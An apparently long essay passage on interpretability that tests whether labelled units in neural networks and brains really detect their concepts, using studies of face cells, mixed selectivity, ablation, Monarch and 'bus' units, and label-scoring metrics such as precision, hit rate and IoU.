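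Fisher information is a poor guide when a population is too small for its noise level. In a large population with moderate, mostly independent noise, most of the precision comes from the slopes of the tuning curves, which a threshold near the peak discards.

### Faces as points in a space

Face cells appear to share some of this arrangement, with many dimensions instead of one circle. Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, treated each face as a point whose coordinates describe its shape and surface appearance. Each cell fired in proportion to how far the face lay along a single axis of this space. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, the space had 50 dimensions, and the recordings came from 205 neurons in two macaques shown 2,000 faces. A cell whose axis combined nose width with eye size wouldn't respond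 to a change in lip shape.

A cell that responds to a face's position on a single axis can't identify the face, since all faces at the same position produce the same response. Chang and Tsao confirmed this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but produced the same response in a single cell. They could reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at from the responses of enough cells with different axes.

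The geometry also affects what a researcher sees in a cell's top images. Suppose the 50 coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two random faces are then typically √(2 × 50) = 10 units apart. Two faces from the top 0.5% along a cell's axis nearly agree on that coordinate but differ as much as a random pair on the other 49, so they are typically 9.9 units apart. The top faces are therefore almost as varied as a random sample, and someone who names the cell after a person or a type of face among them is probably describing a coincidence.

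In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object that it overturned less than the press reported, since researchers had proposed population coding of faces decades earlier. Their objection concerns the result's novelty and reach, and doesn't undermine the evidence for graded responses. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* adds a more serious qualification. It reports that the code in face cells switches during the response to a face, so no single axis describes a cell throughout that response.

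### Single neurons with readable meanings

If every neuron responded along an axis that mixed features such as nose width and eye size, we could not give single neurons ordinary names, whether we went by their peak responses or their whole range. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence that many face cells are easier to name.

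Researchers trained a network called a β-VAE to compress 2,100 photographs of faces into a few numbers and rebuild the photographs from them. A penalty during training encourages each number, or latent unit, to capture a separate way that faces vary. Changing one latent unit might add a smile while leaving the rest of the face almost unchanged. The researchers then compared these units with recordings of 159 neurons from the face patch AM. They scored how far a single latent unit, rather than a blend of several, could account for each neuron's firing. One neuron's firing tracked whether a face was smiling, for example, and another's tracked gender.

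The β-VAE matched single neurons better than all the alternatives did, including ordinary image classifiers and the hand-built face model behind the axis code. It also scored as well against the full set of real neurons as an equally sized subset of those neurons did. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the recordings with random linear mixtures of the neurons, the scores dropped sharply. This control resembles Network Dissection's rotation test and supports the same conclusion, that individual units have a meaning that mixtures of them lack.

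It is less clear how easily people can read those meanings. About 300 people chose labels for 11 latent units from 17 options. On average, 32% chose the same label for a unit, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement was 71% for one unit and 11% for another.

So premise 5 is right about some cells, since a name for one neuron can be informative. But these names describe scales. Both the latent units and the firing rates varied continuously, so a neuron that follows "amount of smile" isn't an on-off smile detector. Describing a whole face still took several neurons. The study's 2020 preprint reports that twelve neurons, each matched to one latent unit, were enough to recognisably reconstruct faces that the model had not seen in training. The closest rival models needed twice as many neurons and produced worse pictures.

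### Cells that combine variables

In other parts of the brain, a neuron's response often depends on several unrelated variables at once. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for this in 2013, to describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex during a complex task. The paper distinguishes linear mixing, in which the effects of the variables add up, from nonlinear mixing, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

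The difference determines what a later stage can compute. Suppose that an animal sees a black or white cue, remembers it, then sees another, and must turn left if the two match and right if they differ. Let m be 1 if the remembered cue is white and 0 if it is black, and let v be the same for the visible cue. A linear neuron has the response

r = αm + βv + γ

Its responses to the two matching pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to α + β + 2γ. So do its responses to the two differing pairs. Any weighted sum of linear neurons has the same property, so a threshold on that sum can never put both matching pairs on one side and both differing pairs on the other. One nonlinear neuron that fires only when both cues are white, with the response mv, is enough to fix this:

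m + v − 2mv

equals 0 for both matching pairs and 1 for both differing pairs.

Anyone who labelled these three neurons would write "remembered white", "visible white" and "white both times". Each label would be correct, even if the neurons were read as simply on or off. But none of the labels would show whether the cues differ, which the animal needs to know and the three neurons together encode.

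*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) found something similar in animals choosing which way to turn while navigating. Some neurons were selective for a single combination of remembered and visible cues, and a relatively small number of cells accurately represented where the reward was. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found more mixed-selectivity neurons in a macaque's prefrontal cortex than in its parietal cortex during a memory task. These neurons may be useful for more than solving puzzles like the matching task, since *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) calculates that mixed codes also resist noise better.

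### More concepts than units

Artificial networks also have reason to spread concepts over units because a network may need to represent far more features than a layer has neurons. If only a few features are present at a time, the network can give each one its own pattern of activity across shared neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

A hypothetical layer of four units can store six concepts by giving each concept a different pair of units. Units 1 and 2 might stand for buses, 1 and 3 for cradles, 1 and 4 for fire escapes, and 3 and 4 for dogs, with two pairs left over. Each unit belongs to three concepts, so each is polysemantic. Unit 1 alone doesn't distinguish a bus from a cradle, but the pair of active units does. If the buses in the probe dataset produce slightly higher activations than the cradles, the top images for unit 1 will all show buses, and the unit will appear to represent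 only buses.

Graded activations also help identify two concepts that occur together. A picture with a large bus and a small dog might produce activations of 3, 3, 1 and 1. The only two concepts that fit those numbers are buses at strength 3 and dogs at strength 1. After a cut at zero, all four units are on, and three pairs of concepts fit equally well. If both concepts had the same strength, the graded activations would be ambiguous too. Superposition causes this interference, which stays low only while few concepts are active at once.

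Mu and Andreas judged 31% of units to be polysemantic. Superposition would produce such units, but a unit can also respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

If a layer's meaning lies in patterns across its units, researchers can look for those patterns directly. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues collected whole-layer activations for a million images and tried four standard ways of finding their main directions of variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations vary independently, and these don't have to be at right angles.

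Dey and colleagues first tested these methods on 28 artificial filters that respond to stripes, where they already knew which properties varied. The filters differed in stripe width, angle and phase (where the dark and light bands fall). ICA recovered all three properties, PCA missed the angle, and the other two methods recovered nothing. They then tested the first two layers of GoogLeNet, where earlier researchers had sorted the neurons by hand. They expected seven properties in each layer, three for stripes and four for colour contrasts. ICA again found all of them, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second.

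A single component covered a whole scale, such as vertical stripes from wide to narrow. Labeling neurons separately would split that scale into pieces, each named after the width one neuron prefers. But a person still had to judge from generated pictures what was changing along each component, and Dey and colleagues warn that people tend to see what they expect. They had no numerical test of whether an interpretation was right. The first two layers are also the easiest, and there were no known right answers for later ones.

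### Whether networks need class-selective units

Premise 5 is also a claim about cause, because it treats the labelled unit as something that the rest of the network relies on. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for units that prefer one class of image. They scored each unit with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

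where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. This has the same form as the face selectivity index. They then ablated units one at a time, by fixing their activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network became.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead people about how a network works.

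Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely show in overall accuracy because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The more selective the unit was, the larger the drop in the worst-affected class tended to be.

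The network uses its bed unit to recognise bedrooms and relies on it little for other classes. It must also use other units for bedrooms, because otherwise removing the bed unit would have lowered accuracy far more. On average, removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Ablation can also underestimate a unit's importance if other units duplicate its work, and it doesn't show whether the network had to develop such units.

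To address that last problem, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units, then measured how well the resulting networks classified images.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
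| The same, with selectivity penalised | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| The same, with a heavier penalty | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |

In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy far more, to about 25% in the first network when the reward was strong.

The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so some class selectivity may have survived there.

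Networks can therefore classify images well with very few class-selective units. An ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has, as the bedroom example shows. A unit with a low score can also have a clear meaning, because the index compares classes. For example, a perfect grass detector might respond equally to half of the classes in a large set and score only about 0.33. The timing of the test matters too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later.

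### Narrow units that tile a scale

Defenders of on-off labels can reasonably object that the example of the eight units uses too few. Two hundred units, each on for a different 1.8 degrees, would cover the whole circle and give any direction to within 0.9 degrees. Every unit would be a true detector with an accurate label, and together they would represent a continuous quantity. Place cells in the brain come close to this. Each fires when an animal is in one particular part of its surroundings, and a set of them covers the whole area.

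Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025). They studied how the model decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than letters on a page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. In one example, the lines hold at most 50 characters. The next word is either "tin", which would bring the line to 46, or "aluminum", which would bring it to 51 and so must go on a new line.

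To find out how the model represents the count, the team split its early-layer activity into features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten features tracked the number of characters in the line. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for longer lines covered wider ranges. At most counts, two neighbouring features were active.

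Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. They call the curve a manifold, meaning a shape on which one can move continuously. They explain it as a compromise between giving every count its own dimension, which would take up too much room, and placing all the counts on a single straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

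Interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Deleting the dimensions that contain it made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. In the example, where the line was 42 characters long, replacing the average activity for 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

Each of the ten features could have a fair label, such as "35 to 55 characters into the line", so narrow units do tile a graded quantity here, as the reply predicts. Their activations are graded too, and the team could rebuild the curve closely from the ten features because the strengths of the two or three active ones show where between them the count lies. With strengths reduced to on and off, ten features that overlap in pairs would distinguish only about ten ranges, averaging roughly 15 characters each, which is far too coarse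 for choosing between "tin" and "aluminum". Even with the strengths, classifiers trained to read the count from the early layers were typically wrong by about 5 characters. Later parts of the model sharpen the estimate by combining several components.

The tiles may also result partly from the method, which describes activity with as few active features as possible and so favours cutting a curve into short pieces. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and they call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The curve is simpler, but they could draw it only because they knew to sort the text by character count. For a concept without an obvious scale, a researcher may have only the pieces to start from.

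## Do labelled units detect their concept?

The label "bus detector" fits a unit only if most inputs that push it above the threshold show a bus, and most inputs that show a bus push it above the threshold. Anyone who knows which inputs show a bus can check both conditions by counting.

### Four counts and their names

A threshold sorts inputs into four groups. These are the counts for one AlexNet unit, with the threshold set just below the 60 photographs that activate it most:

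| | Monarch butterflies | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 59 | 1 |
| Below the threshold | 1,182 | 720,294 |

When images are counted instead of pixels, precision (the share of images turning the unit "on" that show the concept) is 59/60, or 98%. The hit rate (the share of images with the concept that turn the unit "on") is 59/1,241, or 4.8%. The false-alarm rate (the share of images without the concept that turn the unit "on") is 1/720,295, or about 0.0001%. Informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.048, on a scale where 1 is a perfect detector and 0 is a unit that is "on" equally often with and without the concept.

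Papers use these names inconsistently. In most of machine learning, "recall" means the hit rate. Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for what is called precision here, and "precision" for the hit rate, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity rather than the activity as a prediction of the concept. Both choices are legitimate, but a reader who misses the swap will draw the opposite conclusion from a table of results.

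### The Monarch unit

The counts above come from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020). The team included Bowers, who had earlier defended grandmother cells. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They then tested the selectivity of 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers, using several measures that other researchers had relied on separately.

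Earlier work called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same object. By that standard the unit in the table, fc6.1199, is an excellent Monarch detector. But Monarchs appear at every level of its activation, including 72 at exactly zero. AlexNet classified those 72 photographs correctly too, so it can recognise a Monarch without any contribution from this unit.

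Even a perfect detector would have had a hit rate of about 4.8%, because sixty places can hold no more than that share of the 1,241 Monarchs. Gale and colleagues therefore also used a measure without a fixed number of places, the share of a unit's favoured class that ranks above the first image from another class. The best unit in the network, another one that favours Monarchs, reached 8%. A single odd photograph can lower this score, but the results were similar when they allowed 5% of the top-ranked images to come from other classes.

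No unit came close to separating a class completely from all the others, and the measures often gave conflicting results. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all units, precision correlated at 0.38 with the index and at only 0.15 with the unit's best informedness.

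The index can mislead because it compares averages, and most activations in these layers are zero. One fc7 unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was the orangutan, at 14%. Depending on the measure, someone could label this unit a maypole, chainsaw or orangutan detector.

Gale and colleagues also tested labels based on synthetic images. For each unit, they generated 100 images designed to activate it strongly and asked five or six people whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the people said yes for 59% of output units, but for only 3% to 4% of units in the two hidden layers tested. For those hidden units, the object people named usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

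### Rare classes and false alarms

Gale and colleagues also used a looser threshold, choosing for each unit the threshold and class that gave the highest informedness. For fc6.1199, the class was again Monarchs, with an informedness of 0.82. They report that over 99% of the images above the unit's threshold were not Monarchs, and treat this as strong evidence that the unit is a poor detector.

This number, which the study calls a false-alarm rate, is 1 minus the precision. A figure in the journal version labels it more accurately as a false-alarm proportion. The false-alarm rate as defined above is far lower. Since 72 Monarchs have zero activation, the hit rate at any threshold above zero is at most 1,169/1,241, or 94.2%. Subtracting the informedness of 0.82 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 12.2%.

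These figures are compatible because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images, or one in about 581. With 580 other images for every Monarch, precision P depends on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F as follows:

P = H / (H + 580F)

The unit's activation exceeds the threshold for 94.2% of Monarch images (H) and 12.2% of other images (F). That is about 1,170 Monarchs and 88,000 other images, so the unit's precision (P) is 1.3%. If Monarchs made up half of the images, the same unit with the same threshold would have a precision of 89%.

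The reported 99% is also slightly too high. The unit with the best informedness, 0.91, has a false-alarm rate of at most 9%, so at least 1.9% of the images above its threshold must be Monarchs. This doesn't change the argument, because 98% would look just as bad.

Informedness is a poor guide to precision when the class is rare. In the table, the hit rate stays at 90% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

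| False-alarm rate | Informedness | Precision for Monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.89 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.8999 | 94% |

A permissive threshold will therefore produce mostly false alarms, even for a very informative unit. When fc6.1199 exceeds its looser threshold, the odds that the image shows a Monarch rise almost eightfold, and later layers could well use that information. But the label is still a bad guide to what the image shows, because someone who concluded "Monarch" whenever the unit was "on" would be wrong nearly 99 times in 100.

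Favourable results also need to be corrected for how rarely the concept appears. The aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues described in 2020 separated aeroplane pictures from others with 85.6% accuracy, but half of the test pictures showed aeroplanes. If the unit had the same error rate on pictures with and without aeroplanes, and aeroplanes appeared in one photograph in 100, about 6% of the photographs it flagged would show an aeroplane.

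A quantile threshold can make high precision impossible. The top 0.5% of Gale's images would be 3,608 photographs, nearly three times the number of Monarchs, so no unit could have a precision above 34% for Monarchs at that cut. Oikarinen and Weng saw a similar effect when they sampled images from further down the ranking. Their labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but were only slightly related to what the top 1% and 5% showed. They found this unsurprising because their probe set had few images of each high-level concept. Colours, which are much more common, stayed more consistent.

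### The "bus" units

Another objection to Gale's test is that a unit may track something other than an ImageNet class. For example, a unit could detect orange-and-black wings perfectly and still be poor at detecting Monarchs. Gale and colleagues accept something like this, concluding that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. On this view, the unit may still be useful, but "Monarch detector" is the wrong name for it.

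Gale and colleagues also tested labels they hadn't chosen themselves. Network Dissection had labelled 49 units "bus" in three networks: seven in VGG-16 and 17 in GoogLeNet, both trained on scenes, and 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They showed these networks 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 images were of buses.

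Nearly every bus image activated nearly every unit to some extent, and every unit's average activation was higher for buses than for other images. But other images often produced the strongest activations. Buses made up at most 58% of any unit's top 100 images, and less than 10% for 26 of the 49 units. A shortage of bus images can't explain this, because there were three times as many of them as places in the top 100.

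| Unit | IoU for "bus" | Average activation, buses | Average activation, other images | Precision in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes, unit 20 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53% |
| GoogLeNet, scenes, unit 824 | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet, unit 494 | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet, unit 582 | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58% |

Unit 494 had the highest IoU of the 25 units in its network, but none of its top 100 images was of a bus. Unit 582 had a lower IoU but the highest precision of all 49 units.

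The comparison isn't entirely fair to Network Dissection, which scored pixels in a different set of photographs. An ImageNet photograph has one class label, so a unit's response to a bus in the background counts as a false alarm if the photograph belongs to another class. A unit's activations could also overlap well with the areas that buses cover but peak on small patches of other things. These differences could considerably lower the precision of a good unit.

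They can't explain all of the failures, though. Gale and colleagues also looked at the four example pictures that Network Dissection's own website shows for each unit. For 20 of the 49 "bus" units, none of the four pictures contained a bus.

### What a detector should be able to do

Gale and colleagues regard the choice of standard as a matter of terminology. Under the strictest standard, only units that separate a class perfectly are detectors. Some units in small recurrent networks, which process words or letters in sequence, meet it. A more moderate standard requires a single threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Gale and colleagues accept that someone might defend a lower standard, but they think a unit that detects only 8% of a class, even with perfect precision, should not be called a detector.

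When the class is rare, a unit can pass or fail the moderate standard depending on whether we compare rates or numbers of images. fc6.1199 passes easily on rates, since it is "on" for up to 94% of Monarchs and at most 12% of other images. On numbers, it fails at the same threshold, with about 75 false alarms for every hit. Comparing numbers seems closer to what people expect from a detector, because when a unit that passes is "on", the concept is probably present. To pass, a unit needs both precision and a hit rate above 50%, which implies an IoU above one third, compared with Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

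### Hit rates in later studies

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) tested labels on a layer of 64 neurons in a scene classifier. For each label, the study compared how often the neuron was active for images of the labelled concept and for other images. Two of the labels from CLIP-Dissect did reasonably well. The "bathroom" neuron was active for 93% of bathrooms and 44% of other images, and the "dresser" neuron for 95% and 66%. But one "restaurants" neuron was active for 55% of restaurants and 59% of other images, and a "dining" neuron for 7% and 50%. These last two have negative informedness, so their activity is evidence against the labelled concept. The study confirmed only eight of the CLIP-Dissect labels.

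*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), a follow-up on the same network, took labels from a system that searches about two million Wikipedia categories. The paper used pictures from Google Images to measure false alarms at several thresholds, each a percentage of the neuron's highest recorded activation.

| Label | Hit rate above 0 | False-alarm rate above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
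|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Skyscraper, one neuron | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper, four neurons all active | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The "central reservation" neuron is active for almost every picture of a central reservation, but also for 85% of pictures without one. Raising the threshold removes most of these false alarms. It must also remove some hits, but the published table gives hit rates only for the lowest threshold, so we can't tell whether removing the false alarms is worth losing those hits. Requiring four "skyscraper" neurons to be active together cuts false alarms by more than 80% and still detects four-fifths of the skyscrapers, which suggests the group carries information that a single neuron doesn't.

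The study interprets its false-alarm rates as error margins. On this reading, when the "buffet" neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum, the conclusion that a buffet is present is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. This confuses the false-alarm rate, which is the share of pictures without a buffet that exceed the threshold, with the share of detections that are wrong. If one picture in 100 shows a buffet and 12.4% of the other 99 exceed the threshold, more than 90% of detections will be wrong. The stated margin would be right only if buffets appeared in about half of all pictures.

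The false-alarm rates partly carried over to new photographs. Crowd workers added missing annotations to 1,050 images from the classifier's own dataset. On these images, the rate for "central reservation" at the 40% threshold fell from 19.7% to 14.9%, while the rate for "buffet" at the 20% threshold rose from 12.4% to 25.8%.

Like CoSy, Ji and colleagues test units on pictures generated from their labels, which gives another estimate of the hit rate. They count a hit when a picture activates the unit above the threshold for its top 1% of ordinary images. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the hit rate was 45% for labels from Network Dissection, 46% for those from MILAN, and 55% to 58% for those from CLIP-Dissect, depending on the word list. These rates are well above the 1% expected for random images, but with Network Dissection and MILAN, more than half of the pictures made to match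 the label don't strongly activate the unit.

Their own method scored 86%, partly because it discards every label that scores below the average and then averages the rest. Without that step, it scored 73%. The step can still be useful for individual units. From the same top images of a ResNet-18 neuron, the method derived two labels, one about small round whiskers and one about a curly, dense coat. Pictures generated to match the first label strongly activated the neuron 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second. The top images alone gave no reason to reject the first label.

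Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to SAND, a method that hides the parts of each image that a unit doesn't respond to before choosing a label. When they tightened the threshold from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, scores fell for every method. In a ResNet-50's last group of layers, 38% of the pictures made from SAND's labels exceeded the stricter threshold, compared with 23% for CLIP-Dissect, 12% for Network Dissection and 8% for MILAN.

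So a single label can have several hit rates, and a hit rate means little without its threshold. The fall in hit rate at the stricter threshold doesn't by itself prove that the units respond by degrees, because a stricter threshold can't raise a hit rate. A categorical unit would also lose hits if the new threshold fell inside its cluster of high activations.

Some low scores may reflect bad generated pictures rather than bad labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 43% for a classifier trained on satellite images, compared with 57% for one trained on ordinary scenes. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between satellite images and what the generator can draw.

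### Scores that can't tell a good label from a bad one

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which of the many ways to score a label would reveal that the label was wrong. Their example is a unit that is "on" for pets. Given six pictures, it is "on" for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
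| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out "pet" as the right label. Precision is equally high for "animal", because everything that turns the unit "on" is both a pet and an animal, and the hit rate is equally high for "dog" and "cat", because the unit is "on" for all dogs and all cats.

They turned this example into two tests and applied them to 18 scoring measures. The missing-labels test takes the correct label for a unit and deletes the concept's annotation from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds the annotation to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They ran the tests on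 units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

| Measure | Real units whose score fell, annotations removed | Real units whose score fell, annotations added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
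| Correlation, half of the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |

F1 is 2PH/(P + H), an average of precision and hit rate that is low if either is low. It always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity and the area under the curve of precision against hit rate also passed. Two measures gave inconclusive results, and the remaining 11 failed.

Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. If an imaginary unit detected Gale's 1,241 Monarchs perfectly and half of the annotations were then deleted, its hit rate would still be 100%. About 620 Monarchs would now count as false alarms, but among 720,000 other images they would raise the false-alarm rate only to 0.09%. Informedness would drop from 1 to 0.9991, while IoU would drop from 1 to 0.5. One of the failed measures, the average of the hit rate and the share of other images that stay below the threshold, is informedness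 rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gale and colleagues were right that precision among the top 60 images makes a unit look better than it is, but informedness barely drops when a label covers only half of what turns the unit "on".

The tests also cast doubt on scores from generated pictures. These scores measure only the hit rate, so they favour labels that are too specific, such as "zebra" for unit C, which responds to stripes. Ji and colleagues' labels tend to be more specific than those of older methods, so some of their advantage may come from this bias.

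Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, and random additions only crudely imitate a real mistake. But when they replaced the random additions with genuine broader categories, the results were essentially the same.

IoU and F1 pass even though they use only on-off values. Correlation uses the full activations, yet it fails when half of the inputs come from the top of the unit's range. For the first two premises, the main problem is therefore checking a label mostly against inputs that activate the unit strongly, and binarisation is a smaller one. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose correct labels were known, measuring how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones (1 is perfect). Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67. They suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because binarisation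 discards useful information and no single threshold suits every unit.

Network Dissection uses IoU, so it doesn't share the main fault, but many of the units it labelled "bus" still detected buses poorly. Even when a sound measure picks the best available label for a unit, that label can be a poor description, and Network Dissection accepts it if its IoU is above 0.04.

Most human evaluations have had the main fault, because raters usually see only the images that activate a unit most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead showed crowd workers images from a neuron's whole activation range and asked them to mark those that showed the labelled concept. Rare concepts were a problem here too, because the workers made mistakes on about 13% of images. For a concept present in one image in 1,000, false reports would outnumber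 correct ones by about 150 to one. The team reduced the problem by sampling more of the images likely to affect the result and combining the workers' answers with a model's estimate of whether the concept was present.

They tested labels from five methods on 200 neurons in two image classifiers. The average correlation between the presence of the concept and the neuron's activation ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the method. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The workers' remaining errors probably lowered the correlations somewhat. The team also blames methods that use only the strongest activations, because they think these methods produce labels too specific to describe the weaker ones.

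## What lies below the threshold

A label taken from a unit's strongest activations often describes its weaker ones badly. How much this matters depends on what the weaker activations do. Premise 3, that they matter little, would hold if they corresponded to nothing in particular in the input, or to something that the rest of the network doesn't use. Researchers can test the first possibility by labelling the weaker activations and the second by removing them.

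### Five ranges instead of one threshold

La Rosa and colleagues did both, working mainly with the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on photographs of scenes. In their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, they sorted all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, an algorithm that groups numbers so that each lies close to its group's average. For each range, they then searched for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas's original search took about an hour per unit for a single range. The new search takes less than two minutes because it estimates the highest IoU each formula could reach and skips those that can't have the highest.

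Higher activation ranges tended to get more specific formulas. Unit 455 responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. Unit 368's ranges had less in common, with windmills, closets and amusement parks appearing at different levels. A label based only on the highest activations would be too narrow for unit 455, and for unit 368 it would leave out unrelated things that also activate the unit.

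The lower activations often fell around whatever the higher ones marked. Some of this may come from enlarging the activation map to the size of the photograph. Interpolation puts intermediate values between a strong position and its weak neighbours, so every peak is surrounded by them. A unit that responded only to aeroplanes would therefore seem to respond moderately to the sky around them. Testing the unit on pictures of sky without aeroplanes would show whether the moderate response was real.

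The labels depend on the position of the range as well as its size. Looser thresholds favour large concepts, so La Rosa and colleagues compared ranges of equal size from the top and bottom of the scale for 100 units. The two ends produced different mixtures of colours, objects and scenes. As the top range widened, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. Concept size alone can't explain this shift, because annotated colours and objects cover similar areas on average.

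### Labels that an untrained network also gets

The lowest range rarely got a specific label. Its formula usually joined colours or very common things, as in "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across units. To test whether units really respond to these things, La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to networks with random weights, where every range got labels of this kind. They therefore call these default labels, which the search returns when activations have no systematic relationship to the annotated concepts.

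For each range, the table gives the share of 128 randomly chosen units that have a default label. DenseNet161 is a second scene classifier, and the layer examined has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative.

| Range | ResNet18, with ReLU | DenseNet161, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

In both networks, default labels are commonest near zero, which is the bottom of the scale in ResNet18 and the middle in DenseNet161.

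A default label can have a high IoU. Suppose that a range takes up 34% of all pixels, scattered at random, and that three common colours cover 54% of all pixels. Then 54% of the range's pixels lie on those colours and 34% of the coloured pixels lie in the range, so

IoU = 1 / (1/0.54 + 1/0.34 − 1) ≈ 0.26

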